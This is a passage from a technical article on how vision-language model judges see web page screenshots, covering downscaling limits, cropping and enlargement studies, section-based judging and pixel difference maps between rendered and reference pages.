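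| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 megapixels | 5.9 pixels |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 megapixels | 8.8 pixels |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 megapixels | 10.9 pixels |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 30.72 megapixels | 14 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the longest side | 4.5 pixels |
| Other Claude models | 1,568 pixels on the longest side | 2.7 pixels |

Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 visual tokens per image, but the long page reaches the limit on its longest side first, so it shrinks to 412 × 2576 pixels and uses only 1,380 tokens. The loss of detail comes from the page's shape, so cutting the page into sections would avoid most of it. The service that passes on the image can also shrink it. Fu and colleagues reached Claude Opus 4.7 through Claude Code, which reduced the longest side to 2,000 pixels.

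OpenAI accepts up to 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels per image, and the example page needs 10,000. But some models and settings have lower limits. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, GPT-5.6 reduces a 6000 × 6000 image to 2,500 patches at the "high" detail setting. To fit into 2,500 patches, the example page would have to shrink to at most half its width and height, leaving text no more than 7 pixels high. The "high" setting is therefore wrong for small faults, and OpenAI recommends it only for tasks that don't need the original resolution or precise coordinates.

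At 1.02 megapixels, the pricing page fits within every limit in the table except Gemma's. So for a single screen at ordinary resolution, a crop usually contains only pixels the model has already received. It may still help, because it changes more than which pixels the model receives.

### Four changes at once

Suppose the clipped label, which measures 120 × 20 pixels, is part of the long page. After the fourfold shrinking it measures 30 × 5 pixels and covers less than a fifth of one 28 × 28 patch. A developer cuts the label out of the original screenshot, enlarges it to 480 × 80 pixels and adds it to the prompt. This changes four things:

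- The new image shows the label without its surroundings.
- The vision encoder processes the label again, separately from the rest of the page.
- The label now takes up 54 visual tokens instead of sharing one or two with its surroundings.
- The model receives pixels that the shrinking had removed.

A model with a large enough budget to receive the whole page at full size doesn't need crops if they help only by supplying new pixels, but it could still benefit from them if the extra tokens help.

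Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. The questions came from three benchmarks. V* has 191 questions about the attributes and positions of small objects in photographs. The researchers also used 844 questions from ZoomBench about other fine details and, for the two Qwen models only, 1,000 questions from TextVQA about text in photographs.

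They first shrank each image by a chosen amount, at most to a seventeenth of its pixels, which is about fourfold per side. They then looked for questions that a model answered wrongly at first but correctly once it also received a crop of the right region from the original image. They found 2,753 of these "rescued" failures. For each one, they replaced the crop with cheaper substitutes:

- To reuse tokens, they gave the model the region's visual tokens from the first pass again, without running the encoder. They tried three versions.
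- To isolate the region, they either painted over the background or cut the region out of the shrunken image without enlarging it.
- To get finer tokens, they cut the region out of the shrunken image and enlarged it. The result is blurry and contains no new detail, but it takes up more tokens.

They also ran a sham for every substitute and for the original crop, applying the same operation to a random region of the same size. A second image makes the prompt longer and can change an answer by chance. If a random crop also fixes the answer, the fix can't be attributed to the content of the right crop. The researchers therefore counted a fix only when the real version worked and its sham didn't.

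They then assigned each failure to the method that fixed it with the least compute. The table shows each method's share of the failures when images were shrunk 17-fold. The V* and ZoomBench figures combine all three models, while the TextVQA figures give the range across the two Qwen models.

| Cheapest fix | V* | ZoomBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the first tokens | 13% | 12% | 4–6% |
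| Isolate the region | 21% | 15% | 9–10% |
| Enlarge the pixels already seen | 42% | 32% | 33–38% |
| Add new pixels | 23% | 41% | 48–51% |

Enlarging pixels the model had already seen fixed 47% to 73% of the rescued failures, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 1% to 3% for the sham control. These figures are higher than those in the table because enlargement also fixed many failures that a method that takes less compute could fix.

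Even a blurry enlargement can help, because the region then covers more patches and each token summarises a smaller part of it. In one photograph, the purple of a bag was visible in the shrunken image, but Qwen2.5-VL named the colour only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels eightfold per side. In another, the model mistook a spider on a sail for a bird until it received the original pixels. For a question about a dog, isolating the region at its shrunken size was enough.

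A control test supports this explanation. It used a crop from the original image, reduced to the size the region had in the shrunken image. This crop fixed almost the same failures as an unenlarged crop of the shrunken image, with a difference of at most 1.2 percentage points, so the sharper source made little difference at that size.

### When new pixels matter

Whether a rescued failure needed new pixels depended mainly on how much the image had been shrunk. Averaged over the models, 23% to 50% of rescued failures needed them at 17-fold shrinking, depending on the benchmark, but only 12% to 23% did at fourfold shrinking (twofold per side). The share also fell, from 45% to 16%, among 304 questions that a crop rescued at both levels, so the drop wasn't due to different questions.

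Crops still helped when the model had received every pixel. At full resolution, the two Qwen models answered 79% and 84% of the V* questions correctly, and a crop added 11 to 15 points. Fu and colleagues report a similar case on a real interface with GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger model. It missed a 23 × 23 pixel icon labelled "Chip planner" in all three attempts with the full-size screenshot. When they enlarged the whole screenshot by half, it found the icon every time. Enlargement can therefore still help when the pixel budget is large, at least for details smaller than a patch.

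Results for objects improved until each side of the region was 6 to 12 times its shrunken length, while text got most of the benefit by fourfold enlargement. Enlarging the blurry letters further made results worse, and the share of text failures fixed fell by 16 to 18 points between 8-fold and 32-fold enlargement. This did not happen with text cut from the original image.

These factors are relative to the shrunken image, so fourfold enlargement roughly restores the original size. For objects, enlarging the original pixels to twice their size fixed another 8% to 27% of the failures. A developer who has the original screenshot should crop from it rather than from the shrunken copy, and enlarge small details beyond their original size.

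The shares of failures that needed new pixels are also upper limits, because the main test used only one crop size per region. When the researchers tried every magnification, 68% to 94% of the rescued failures at 17-fold shrinking did not need new pixels.

Adding the crop turned 2% to 6% of all answers from right to wrong, depending on the test, even though it always showed the correct region. On TextVQA at full resolution, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 75.3% without the crop and 75.2% with it, but 39 right answers became wrong. Ge and colleagues didn't investigate why the crop caused these errors.

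Reusing tokens could fix only a small share of the failures, but this doesn't prove that the tokens lacked the needed information in the rest. The training of ProofJudge suggested that a model may fail to use information its tokens already contain. Finer tokens may make that information easier to use.

The results come from small open models tested on photographs and text in photographs, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crop would help a current judge on a web page. The researchers also supplied the right region. When the models had to draw their own boxes on the most heavily shrunken images, the boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions. With those boxes, 33% to 78% of the rescued failures were not fixed by any method, including adding new pixels.

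### Pointing compared with enlarging

In *ZoomGain*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) used crops to build a benchmark of 1,000 questions about small details in photographs. A model described each region twice, once from the full image with the region boxed in red and once from a crop. Another model compared the descriptions and wrote questions about details that appeared only in the description of the crop. One question, for example, was about a runner's shoes, whose colour the first model mentioned only when it described the crop.

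The researchers tested four models with three kinds of input. In the first two, the question includes the runner's location in the scene. In the third, the model receives only the crop, so the question can just refer to "the runner".

| Model | Full image | Full image and crop | Crop and local question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0% | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 80.2% | 90.8% |
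| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.0% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.5% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Adding the crop raised scores by 44 to 48 points. Removing the full image and simplifying the question together raised scores by another 4 to 11 points, though the test can't show which of those two changes helped.

The way Shen and colleagues selected questions inflates the gain. They wrote each question about a detail missing from the description of the full image, then kept it only if two models each answered it correctly from the crop in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A smaller test gives a better idea of the gain on ordinary details. For 300 regions, they wrote questions from the crop alone, without looking for differences between the crop and the full image. The same four models answered 73% to 79% of these correctly with a red box on the full image, and 85% to 89% with the crop. The gain was 7 to 12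 points, compared with 40 to 51 for questions about details that only the crop had revealed.

For these tiny details, enlarging the right region helped much more than marking it with a red box. On the full benchmark, the box raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 32% to 41%, while adding a crop of the region raised it to 80%.

When models couldn't make out a detail, they often answered with something that suited the scene. Nearly all of them named an equipment brand when asked about the logo on a hockey player's trousers, but it was the league's logo. Similarly, a judge that can't read the last letters of the clipped label on the pricing page might assume the full text "Billed annually" is there and report no fault. An enlarged crop would make that guess less likely.

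### Choosing what to enlarge

In both studies, someone had already chosen the region to enlarge. A developer checking a new page has to choose the crops without knowing where the faults are.

DOM boxes are the most exact source of crop coordinates for a rendered page. A program can crop every element with a small margin, but that takes one image per element, and many of the crops would lack the sibling elements needed for comparison. Cropping groups of elements is better. If the pricing page's three buttons span 1,100 pixels, one wide strip contains them all. Enlarged to twice its size, the strip shows the 8-pixel offset as 16 pixels, with both correct buttons beside the low one.

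A fixed grid needs no layout data, and some models have one built in. InternVL3, for example, divides an image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a small overview. But a grid doesn't follow the layout, so its tiles can cut through elements. Dividing the pricing page into four equal tiles would split the middle card down its centre, and no tile would contain a whole card, because the cards are 520 pixels high and the tiles only 400. Overlapping tiles can keep more elements whole but use more tokens.

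The model can also request a crop by naming a region, which a program then enlarges. This is efficient, but the model first has to pick the right region. Four 7-billion-parameter models that can request crops scored only 30% to 34% on Shen and colleagues' benchmark. They are different models from the four in the table, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the ability to zoom clearly didn't ensure that they zoomed in on the right detail.

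### Cropping when the model is unsure

*UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between a model's own answers to decide when to crop. It is for AI agents that have to click on the right element when given an instruction such as "open the settings".

The model first draws eight boxes for the target, with some randomness in each. The system adds the average IoU between the boxes to the model's average confidence in the words and numbers it wrote. If the average IoU is 0.3 and the average confidence is 0.6, the total of 0.9 is below the threshold of 1.0 that the researchers used for one model, so the system crops the screenshot and asks the model again. If the total is above the threshold, the system picks the box that most of the others support.

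The size of the crop depends on how far apart the boxes are. The system drops the two boxes farthest from the middle and calculates

- σ = √(variance of the box centres + average of (box width / 4)²)
- side of the crop = 2 × γ × σ, but at least 512 pixels

It does the same for the height and uses the larger result to make a square. The scale γ can be set to a value such as 2.5. If the centres have a standard deviation of 150 pixels and the boxes are 40 pixels wide, σ is √(150² + 10²), or about 150, and the crop is about 750 pixels wide. If the boxes nearly coincide, the crop is 512 pixels wide.

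Across four models, the largest average gains were 13.4 points on ScreenSpot-Pro (professional software with tiny targets), 10.3 on UI-Vision (another desktop benchmark) and 4.2 on ScreenSpot-v2 (ordinary phone, desktop and web screens). The researchers set the threshold and scale separately for each model and benchmark, so gains on a new task could be smaller.

Cropping nearly every ScreenSpot-v2 screen gave lower accuracy than not cropping and almost doubled the running time. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of context on easy screens. Calculating the crop size made little difference. On ScreenSpot-Pro, one model reached 61.8% accuracy with a calculated size and 61.4% with a fixed crop ratio of 0.3.

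Uncertainty may be a poor guide for a judge that misses faults. If the judge finds no fault with the pricing page in any of its eight answers, there is no disagreement to trigger a closer look. Disagreement could be more useful for catching false alarms, since a fault that appears in only one of eight answers is worth checking again.

### From coarse to fine

GUI-Lens, Fu and colleagues' own system, also finds a place to click, but it narrows the view in steps. Two programs first list the text and components on the screen with their coordinates. The VLM then chooses a region to enlarge or proposes a click. In a separate call, the same model checks a copy of the image with the proposed region or point marked on it. If the check fails, the search starts again from the full screen. Most models may make up to eight crops, and the system enlarges the last one by a factor of up to eight.

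On the full ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemma 4 31B rose from 7.5% to 69.5% and GPT-5.5 from 74.8% to 87.9%. Cropping was the most important part of the system. In a test on 300 examples, removing it lowered GPT-5.5's score by 10.4 points, while removing either the coordinate list or the checks lowered it by less than 2 points. A faster version with at most two crops and no checks still scored 10.3 points higher than a direct click and took only 27% longer.

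A smaller test on 100 examples compared eight models with different pixel budgets.

| Model | Budget in megapixels | Direct click | GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.81 | 6% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 | 19% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 1.81 | 22% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.06 | 39% | 77% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4.22 | 46% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.72 | 82% | 80% |
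| GPT-6.1-Sol | 30.72 | 96% | 95% |

The two GPT models received every screenshot at full size and gained nothing. But they were also the best at clicking without help, so the test can't separate the effect of resolution from the effect of skill. With only 100 examples, losses of one or two points could be chance. Among the other models, the budget alone doesn't explain the gains. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V4.1 have the same budget, but DeepSeek-V4.1, which reasons at length before each step, gained about twice as much.

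With GPT-6.1-Sol, GUI-Lens found two small targets that the direct click had missed, including the "Chip planner" icon, but missed three that the direct click had found. In those three cases, the last step chose a similar but wrong element in the enlarged crop, such as the original file instead of its copy.

Fu and colleagues also ran UI-Zoomer on newer models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it raised GLM-5.3-Flash's score from 18% to 54%. On OSWorld-G, which has ordinary desktop screens, UI-Zoomer lowered the same model's score from 68% to 61%, while GUI-Lens raised it to 85%. Whether zooming helps can therefore depend on the choice of crop.

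### Clicking and judging

Higher click accuracy is weak evidence that crops improve a judge. In a click task, the instruction names the target, so the model only has to find it. A judge doesn't know whether there is a fault or what kind to look for. GUI-Lens can check whether a crop contains the settings icon, but it has no equivalent check for a fault that nobody has described.

Click scoring also allows more error, because a click counts if it lands anywhere inside the element. On a 300 × 48 pixel button, all 14,400 pixels are correct, even if the button sits 8 pixels too low. A model can therefore get much better at clicking without getting any better at noticing misalignment. The agents in *GUITestScape* showed this kind of gap.

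Click tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. OSWorld-G includes 54 instructions whose target isn't on the screen, but Fu and colleagues left them out, so every case they scored had something to find. A judge also has to assess pages without defects, and each enlarged crop gives it another chance to flag something harmless.

No study seems to have run the equivalent test on interface judges. It would show a judge the same faulty and clean pages in three ways: with the screenshot alone, with added crops chosen from the DOM, and with sham crops of random regions of the same size. If the judge found as many faults with the sham crops as with the chosen ones, the benefit would come from the second look rather than from what the crops show. If both kinds of crop raised the false alarm rate, the extra images would be making the judge more critical.

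## Judging a long page section by section

One or two crops aren't enough to judge a long page, because a fault could be anywhere. Cutting the page into sections, such as a header, a product grid and a footer, covers nearly everything in a handful of images and keeps neighbouring elements together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea on web pages in *WebGen-V Bench*.

### How the program cuts and scores a page

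Their program opens the page in an automated browser and cuts it up in four steps:

1. It collects the top-level containers, the HTML elements that developers use to group content (section, div, header and footer).
2. It measures each container's bounding box and keeps the containers that are more than 50 pixels high.
3. It merges containers whose boxes overlap at all, so that a headline and the button that belongs to it stay together.
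4. It saves each resulting section as its own screenshot, along with the section's text, links, images, colours, fonts and box.

Suppose a banner ends at y = 700 and a row of cards starts at y = 690. The boxes overlap by 10 pixels, so the program merges them. This helps if the overlap is a fault, because the merged crop shows both elements. If the cards started at y = 700, the boxes would only touch and each would get its own crop. The height threshold is riskier because an announcement bar 40 pixels high gets no crop, and neither does a section that a fault has squashed to a few pixels.

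The judge is GPT-5, a model from 2025. It receives all the crops in one request, each followed by that section's data, and the written instruction for the page. There is no reference design. It scores every section from 1 to 5 on nine criteria:

- **Text:** correct wording, placement in the right section, and enough contrast to read.
- **Media:** a sensible match between images and nearby text, placement in the right container, and correct size and proportions.
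- **Layout:** no images covering other elements, consistent alignment, and even spacing.

The prompt caps a score at 3 if there is any visible flaw, and at 2 if an image is stretched. For a page with ten sections, the judge gives 90 scores, each with a reason and a suggestion.

### The planted-fault test

Wang and colleagues tested whether sections help the judge find three kinds of fault that people had planted in web pages. Text faults changed the font size, colour or readability. Layout faults distorted the spacing, alignment or position of elements. Media faults resized an image or video or changed its proportions.

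The judge labeled each section degraded or clean for each kind of fault, which makes 30 verdicts for a page with ten sections. Depending on the condition, it received either a full-page screenshot and the raw HTML or the crops with their data.

| Fault | F1, full page | F1, sections | Precision, full page | Precision, sections | Recall, full page | Recall, sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
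| Layout | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Text | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Media | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Precision and recall both rose, so the judge didn't find more faults simply by flagging more sections. Of its reports, 55% were wrong with the full page and 22% with the sections.

It is hard to tell how far this result generalises, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many pages they used, how severe the planted faults were, or how often the judge flagged a page with no faults. The F1 of 0.90 for layout isn't comparable with the 0.48 that ProofJudge reached on phone screens. ProofJudge had to draw a box around the faulty element, while GPT-5 only had to name the kind of fault and the right section, which can be hundreds of pixels high.

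Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the judge's scores would match those of human raters, because people planted the faults but nobody rated the pages. The paper still presents the experiment as a test of consistency with human judgement, and concludes that the method is "a faithful proxy for human judgment".

### Where the gain came from

The crops were only one of several differences between the two conditions. The judge also received each section's text and style data in an orderly form, instead of having to search the raw HTML. If a changed text colour or font size appeared as a value in that data, the judge could find the fault without looking at the picture.

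The judge that saw the full page also had to divide it into sections. If it treated the header and the banner as one section, its fourth section would be the program's fifth. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they matched the judge's sections to the program's, so some faults that the judge found may have counted as errors on its part. The full-page prompt they published also includes an instruction to examine each section's "dedicated screenshot", although the model doesn't get one.

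Image size probably mattered too. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 shrinks an image to fit within 2048 × 2048 pixels, then shrinks it further if its shorter side is still over 768 pixels. A page of 1280 × 8000 pixels becomes 328 × 2048, while a section of 1280 × 800 becomes 1228 × 768. The section is therefore almost four times as wide when sent on its own as it is within the full page.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, accepts the same page at full size, using 10,000 patches, the same number as ten 1280 × 800 pixel crops. For this model, unenlarged crops add no pixels and no finer tokens, so they can help only by isolating each section. Crops would therefore probably help a current OpenAI model less than they helped in the planted-fault test. Claude still shrinks such a page heavily, so crops can help it more.

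Wang and colleagues compared some of the inputs separately, but they measured how well a model could repair a page, not how many faults the judge found. The judge gave feedback based on different combinations of screenshots and text, and a model used the feedback to revise pages that Gemini 2.5 had written. Crops with structured text led to the largest improvements. A full-page screenshot with structured text led to moderate improvements and did worse on alignment and image size. Only the pictures differed between these two combinations, so the crops probably helped independently of the text.

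Repair is an indirect measure, because it also depends on how well the model carries out the suggestions. The revised pages were scored by the same section-by-section method, which may favour feedback produced that way. The next table shows the average number of low scores per page written by GPT-5, before and after one round of repair.

| Criterion | Before repair | After full-page feedback | After section feedback |
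|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 6.12 | 5.93 | 5.80 |
| Spacing | 5.30 | 4.94 | 4.91 |
| Images in the right place | 1.49 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| Images that match the text | 2.07 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| All nine criteria | 17.98 | 16.55 | 15.20 |

Section feedback helped most with images. It made almost no difference to alignment and spacing, even though the judge had its highest F1 on layout in the planted-fault test. If the judge did find more layout faults here, that didn't lead to many more repairs.

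### What cutting a page hides

Some faults are visible only when sections are seen together. Suppose nine sections start 80 pixels from the left edge of the page and the tenth starts at 96. If the program crops each section along its own box, the tenth crop looks as well aligned as the others. An empty 200-pixel gap between two sections lies outside both boxes, so it appears in no crop.

The boxes' coordinates would reveal both faults, but the sample record that Wang and colleagues publish doesn't include them. The record lists a section's headings, text, HTML, links and image files. A simple remedy is to crop full-width strips that meet edge to edge, which keeps the margins and gaps visible.

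Elements that should match can also end up in different sections. If a button near the top has round corners and one near the bottom has square corners, the judge has to compare two sections to notice the difference. It also has to combine information from several sections to judge the page's overall balance, such as whether all the large images are crowded into the top half.

The structure of the whole page is another example. In *LongWebBench*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild 490 real web pages, each more than three screens high, from screenshots. GPT-4o then compared a full-page screenshot of each copy with the original and gave the copy five scores from 0 to 10.

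One of these scores rates section hierarchy. The judge checks whether the copy has the same number of sections, groups them the same way, and keeps the order of title, subtitle and list or card. A copy with a few merged or split sections can still score 7, while one with several missing or added sections scores 4. In one faulty copy, items that belonged under a category appeared at the same level as the category itself. Each item could look perfect in its own crop, because the fault is in how it relates to the rest of the page.

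This kind of judgement doesn't seem to need much fine detail. OpenAI's rules shrink a page ten screens high to 364 × 2048 pixels for GPT-4o, which makes 16-pixel text about 3 pixels high. Even so, the judge's hierarchy scores for 100 copies correlated at 0.74 with the average ratings of three people (1 would be a perfect linear match). The correlation for visual style was lower, at 0.60. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of style and the lack of CSS, but the lost detail may have contributed. Page length had the highest correlation, at 0.92, probably because the prompt gave the judge both heights in pixels.

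### One long image or a series of tiles

A judge may not need the whole page in one image if it sees all the parts in order. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had 13 models build copies of pages from either one long screenshot or a series of screen-sized tiles, ordered from top to bottom. The tiles improved the copies' section hierarchy for 11 of the 13 models. Part of the gain came from avoiding size limits, which kept the two Claude models from processing 44% of the long screenshots.

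One exception, GPT-5.2, scored higher on visual style with tiles (6.45, up from 6.00) but much lower on page length (5.33, down from 7.02). The other, a small open model called GLM-4.1V-9B, often mistook the tiles for separate pages of a website, and its overall score fell from 4.87 to 0.94. A judge could make the same mistake and criticise a page for having no header on its second tile.

### A whole-page view with crops

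*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on tasks such as web design, gives its judge an overview of the full page, then detailed crops from top to bottom. The prompt warns the judge that anything cut off at the edge of a crop is a result of the cropping. Without that warning, the judge could mistake a label that continues in the next crop for a label that the page itself cuts off.

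Four researchers checked the judge's scores and reasons on a sample of 100 tasks and considered about 6% of the scores unreasonable. This is only weak support for the method, because the researchers saw the judge's score before giving their opinion, which may have influenced them, and because the sample also included slides, posters, charts and reports. Ying and colleagues didn't test the judge without the crops, so we can't tell from this check what the crops added.

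*FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work in the design program Figma, also has each judge score a design as a whole. The judge sees all the screens in order, with a summary of the design's layers, and gives 22 scores. It must name the screen or region that supports each score. Seeing the screens together lets the judge penalise a style that changes from one screen to the next.

The overview of a long page is best for checking order, hierarchy and balance, and the crops are best for checking details. Anthropic recommends putting a short text label before each image. A label such as "Section 4 of 10, y = 2400 to 3200" would identify where a crop belongs on the page. Anthropic also warns developers not to crop out important context just to enlarge text.

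### Images, tokens and calls

The number of images was a constraint in 2025. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 could handle about 50 images, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.1 began to do worse with more than 30. The official limits are now much higher. Anthropic accepts 600 images per request, or 100 for models with a context window of 200,000 tokens. OpenAI accepts 1,500, and Google's developer guide *Image understanding* gives a limit of 3,600.

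A page with ten sections is far below all of these limits. But they only show how many images a service accepts, not how many a model can compare reliably. Oversized images can still cause an error. When a request to Claude contains more than 20 images, Anthropic advises keeping both sides of every image to 3,000 pixels or less. An overview 8,000 pixels high sent with 20 crops would be too tall, so the developer should shrink it first.

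On newer Claude models, ten section crops of the example page use 13,340 visual tokens. The shrunken overview adds 1,380, for a total of 14,720. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens, that is about 6 cents per page, compared with about half a cent for the overview alone. With GPT-6 Astra, the full-size page and the ten crops are billed at 12,000 tokens each. Sending the overview at the "high" detail setting reduces it to at most 3,000 tokens.

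Crops can also replace other input. In Wang and colleagues' tests, sections used fewer input tokens than the full-page screenshot with its raw HTML. With GPT-5, input fell from 16,422 to 15,009 tokens per page, but output rose from 20,117 to 25,382, so total cost rose by 23%. It rose by 3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell by 3% with Claude Opus 4.1. These figures cover writing a page and repairing it once, so they don't show the cost of judging alone.

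A developer can send all the crops in one call, as Wang and colleagues did, or make a separate call for each section. With separate calls, the judge can't compare sections unless each call includes the overview again. Repeating the overview would bring the example page to 27,140 visual tokens on Claude, nearly twice as many as a single call. Repeated judging multiplies the difference. *FigmaEval* runs each of its three judges three times, for nine judgements per design. With a separate call for each of ten sections, that would take 90 calls.

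## Difference maps between a rendered page and its reference

A crop shows the judge more detail, but the judge still has to notice any error. If there is an image of the intended page, a program can find every difference from it by comparing pixel values. Software teams already do this in visual regression testing. Before each release, a program takes new screenshots of an app, compares each one with an approved earlier version and sends any difference to a person, who decides whether the team intended it. A VLM judge that receives a difference map makes this decision instead of a person.

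### From two screenshots to a map

The program has to render both pages in the same browser, at the same window size and device pixel ratio, and with the same fonts. Otherwise much of the map will show differences between the two set-ups. Missing fonts distort the map the most. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) discarded 30 cases while building its set of test pages because the browser had no fonts for scripts such as Korean and Thai and drew empty boxes instead of letters.

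Some noise can remain even when the set-ups match. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) trace it to the way browsers soften the edges of letters and shapes, place text at fractions of a pixel and turn font outlines into pixels. Adverts and other content that changes by itself add more noise.

The program then compares the two colours at each position. Kim, Lee and Park (2026), in *VLM-SubtleBench*, average the differences in red, green and blue, then stretch the result so that the largest difference becomes white:

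- D(x, y) = (|R₁ − R₂| + |G₁ − G₂| + |B₁ − B₂|) / 3
- brightness on the map = 255 × D(x, y) / (largest D on the map)

Colour values run from 0 to 255. Suppose the pricing page has white cards (255, 255, 255) on a pale grey background (243, 244, 246), with dark grey text (31, 41, 55). The Basic card's squarer corners cover some background that should be visible. The differences there are 12, 11 and 9, so D is about 11. Where the last letters of "Billed annually" are missing, the differences are 224, 214 and 200, so D is about 213.

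After stretching, the missing letters are white and the corners have a brightness of 13, which is almost black. If the corners were the only fault on the page, the same formula would make them white. The brightness of a fault on such a map therefore depends on what else is wrong with the page. (If the two pages are identical, the largest D is 0, so the program has to skip the division and return a black map.)

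A threshold turns the shades of grey into a mark for "changed". A fixed threshold of 10% of the full range, or 25.5, removes faint noise but also removes the corners. Kim and colleagues mark the pixels above the 90th percentile of D, which are usually the most changed tenth of the image. When less than a tenth of a web page's pixels differ, the 90th percentile is 0, so this method marks every changed pixel, including the noise.

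Finally, the program closes small gaps between the marked pixels, deletes isolated specks and draws a box around each connected group. Kim and colleagues keep at most three groups, and they drop the second and third unless these are at least half as large as the first. On the pricing page, that rule would mark only the button and miss the other two faults. The low button leaves two stripes of 300 × 8 = 2,400 pixels each, while the missing letters cover at most 300 pixels and each corner about 50.

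### Structural similarity

Another common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window x in one image and the same window y in the other,

- SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² its variance, which is high when the window contains both light and dark pixels. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the light and dark pixels are in the same places in both windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for brightness values up to 255. Identical windows score 1. The page's score is the average over all windows, and the individual window scores form a map.

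SSIM is very sensitive to shifts in detail but barely sensitive to changes in flat colour. If a card's background changes from white to the pale grey, its brightness falls from 255 to 244. Neither window has any variance, so the second part of the formula equals 1, and the first part gives a score of 124,447 / 124,567, or 0.999. If a window of black and white stripes, each 4 pixels wide, shifts sideways by 2 pixels, the averages stay the same, but half of the pixels differ and the covariance is 0. The score falls to 58.5 / 32,571, or 0.002.

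Programs often calculate SSIM from brightness alone, so different colours of equal brightness are treated as identical. A judge that relied on SSIM could therefore miss a wrong tint. It could also treat a slight shift in a line of text as severe damage.

### An 8-pixel gap and 25 changed lines

Both measures compare the same position in the two images, so they fail when content moves. Suppose an article has a heading and 25 lines of text. Each line is 16 pixels high, and a new one starts every 24 pixels. The first line should start at y = 100, but the rendered page has 8 extra pixels of space under the heading, so the line starts at y = 108.

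The first line of text covers rows 100 to 116 in the reference and rows 108 to 124 in the rendered page. Of these 24 rows, the first 8 have text only in the reference, the last 8 have text only in the rendered page, and the middle 8 have different parts of the letters in each image. The same happens at the next line, which starts at row 124 in the reference, and at every line after it, so the map marks all 25 lines although the page has only one fault.

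A program can avoid this by matching the elements first. It reads the boxes of both pages from the DOM, pairs elements with the same type and text, and subtracts the positions of their top edges to get each element's shift. It then subtracts the previous element's shift, which leaves only the extra space directly above each element.

| Element | Top in reference | Top in rendered page | Shift | Extra space above |
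|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Line 1 | 100 | 108 | 8 | 8 |
| Line 2 | 124 | 132 | 8 | 0 |
| Line 3 | 148 | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Line 25 | 676 | 684 | 8 | 0 |

The last column shows a difference in only one place, the gap under the heading. The program can then cut each line out of both screenshots and compare the two crops. If line 12 also has the wrong colour, it is the only line whose crops differ. On the first map, the other marks would have hidden that second fault.

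*VisRefiner* (Deng, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how the *Design2Code* benchmark scores rebuilt pages. The benchmark pairs blocks in the rebuilt page with blocks in the reference and measures how much of the page these pairs account for. For each pair, it then compares the characters, the positions of the block centres and the colours, using a formula designed to reflect how different two colours look to people. This solves most of the problem, but because the position score uses each block's own shift, one wrong gap still slightly lowers the score of every block below it. For example, a gap that is 8 pixels too tall on a page 800 pixels high shifts those blocks by 1% of the page's height.

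Matching can also go wrong. Three buttons that all say "Choose plan" have the same type and text, so the program has to pair them by order or position. If a column is slightly too narrow, its lines break at different words and no longer match the lines in the reference, so matching whole paragraphs is safer. If the reference exists only as an image, a model has to detect its elements first, which introduces more errors.

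Once the elements are matched, the program can also give the judge the differences as text. *ACE* (2026), a system that edits slide presentations, gives its judge an indented list of changed properties. The indentation shows, for example, that a new fill colour belongs to a table cell and not to the text inside it. An empty list could mean that the editing agent skipped the slide or that the slide already met the request, so the judge also receives a description of the original slides. It receives images only when a picture or drawing has changed. For the pricing page, such a list could show that the Basic card's corner radius is 4 pixels instead of 16, which is clearer than four dark specks on a difference map.

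### Which differences are harmless

A program that matches elements correctly still can't determine which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues built WUICC-bench to test whether models can report the changes a reviewer needs to know about and ignore the rest.

GPT-5.1 received the HTML of a page and one of 37 rules, made the change and wrote a caption for it. Thirty of the rules are "meaningful", such as removing a button, editing a title, reordering a menu or switching to a dark theme. The other seven are "non-meaningful", such as a small shift in position, a minor change in spacing or colour, or an updated date. The caption for these is a fixed phrase meaning that nothing changed. Reviewers then discarded 22% of the samples, mostly because the change didn't show up in the screenshots. That left 9,906 pairs, 8,583 with a meaningful change and 1,323 with a non-meaningful one.

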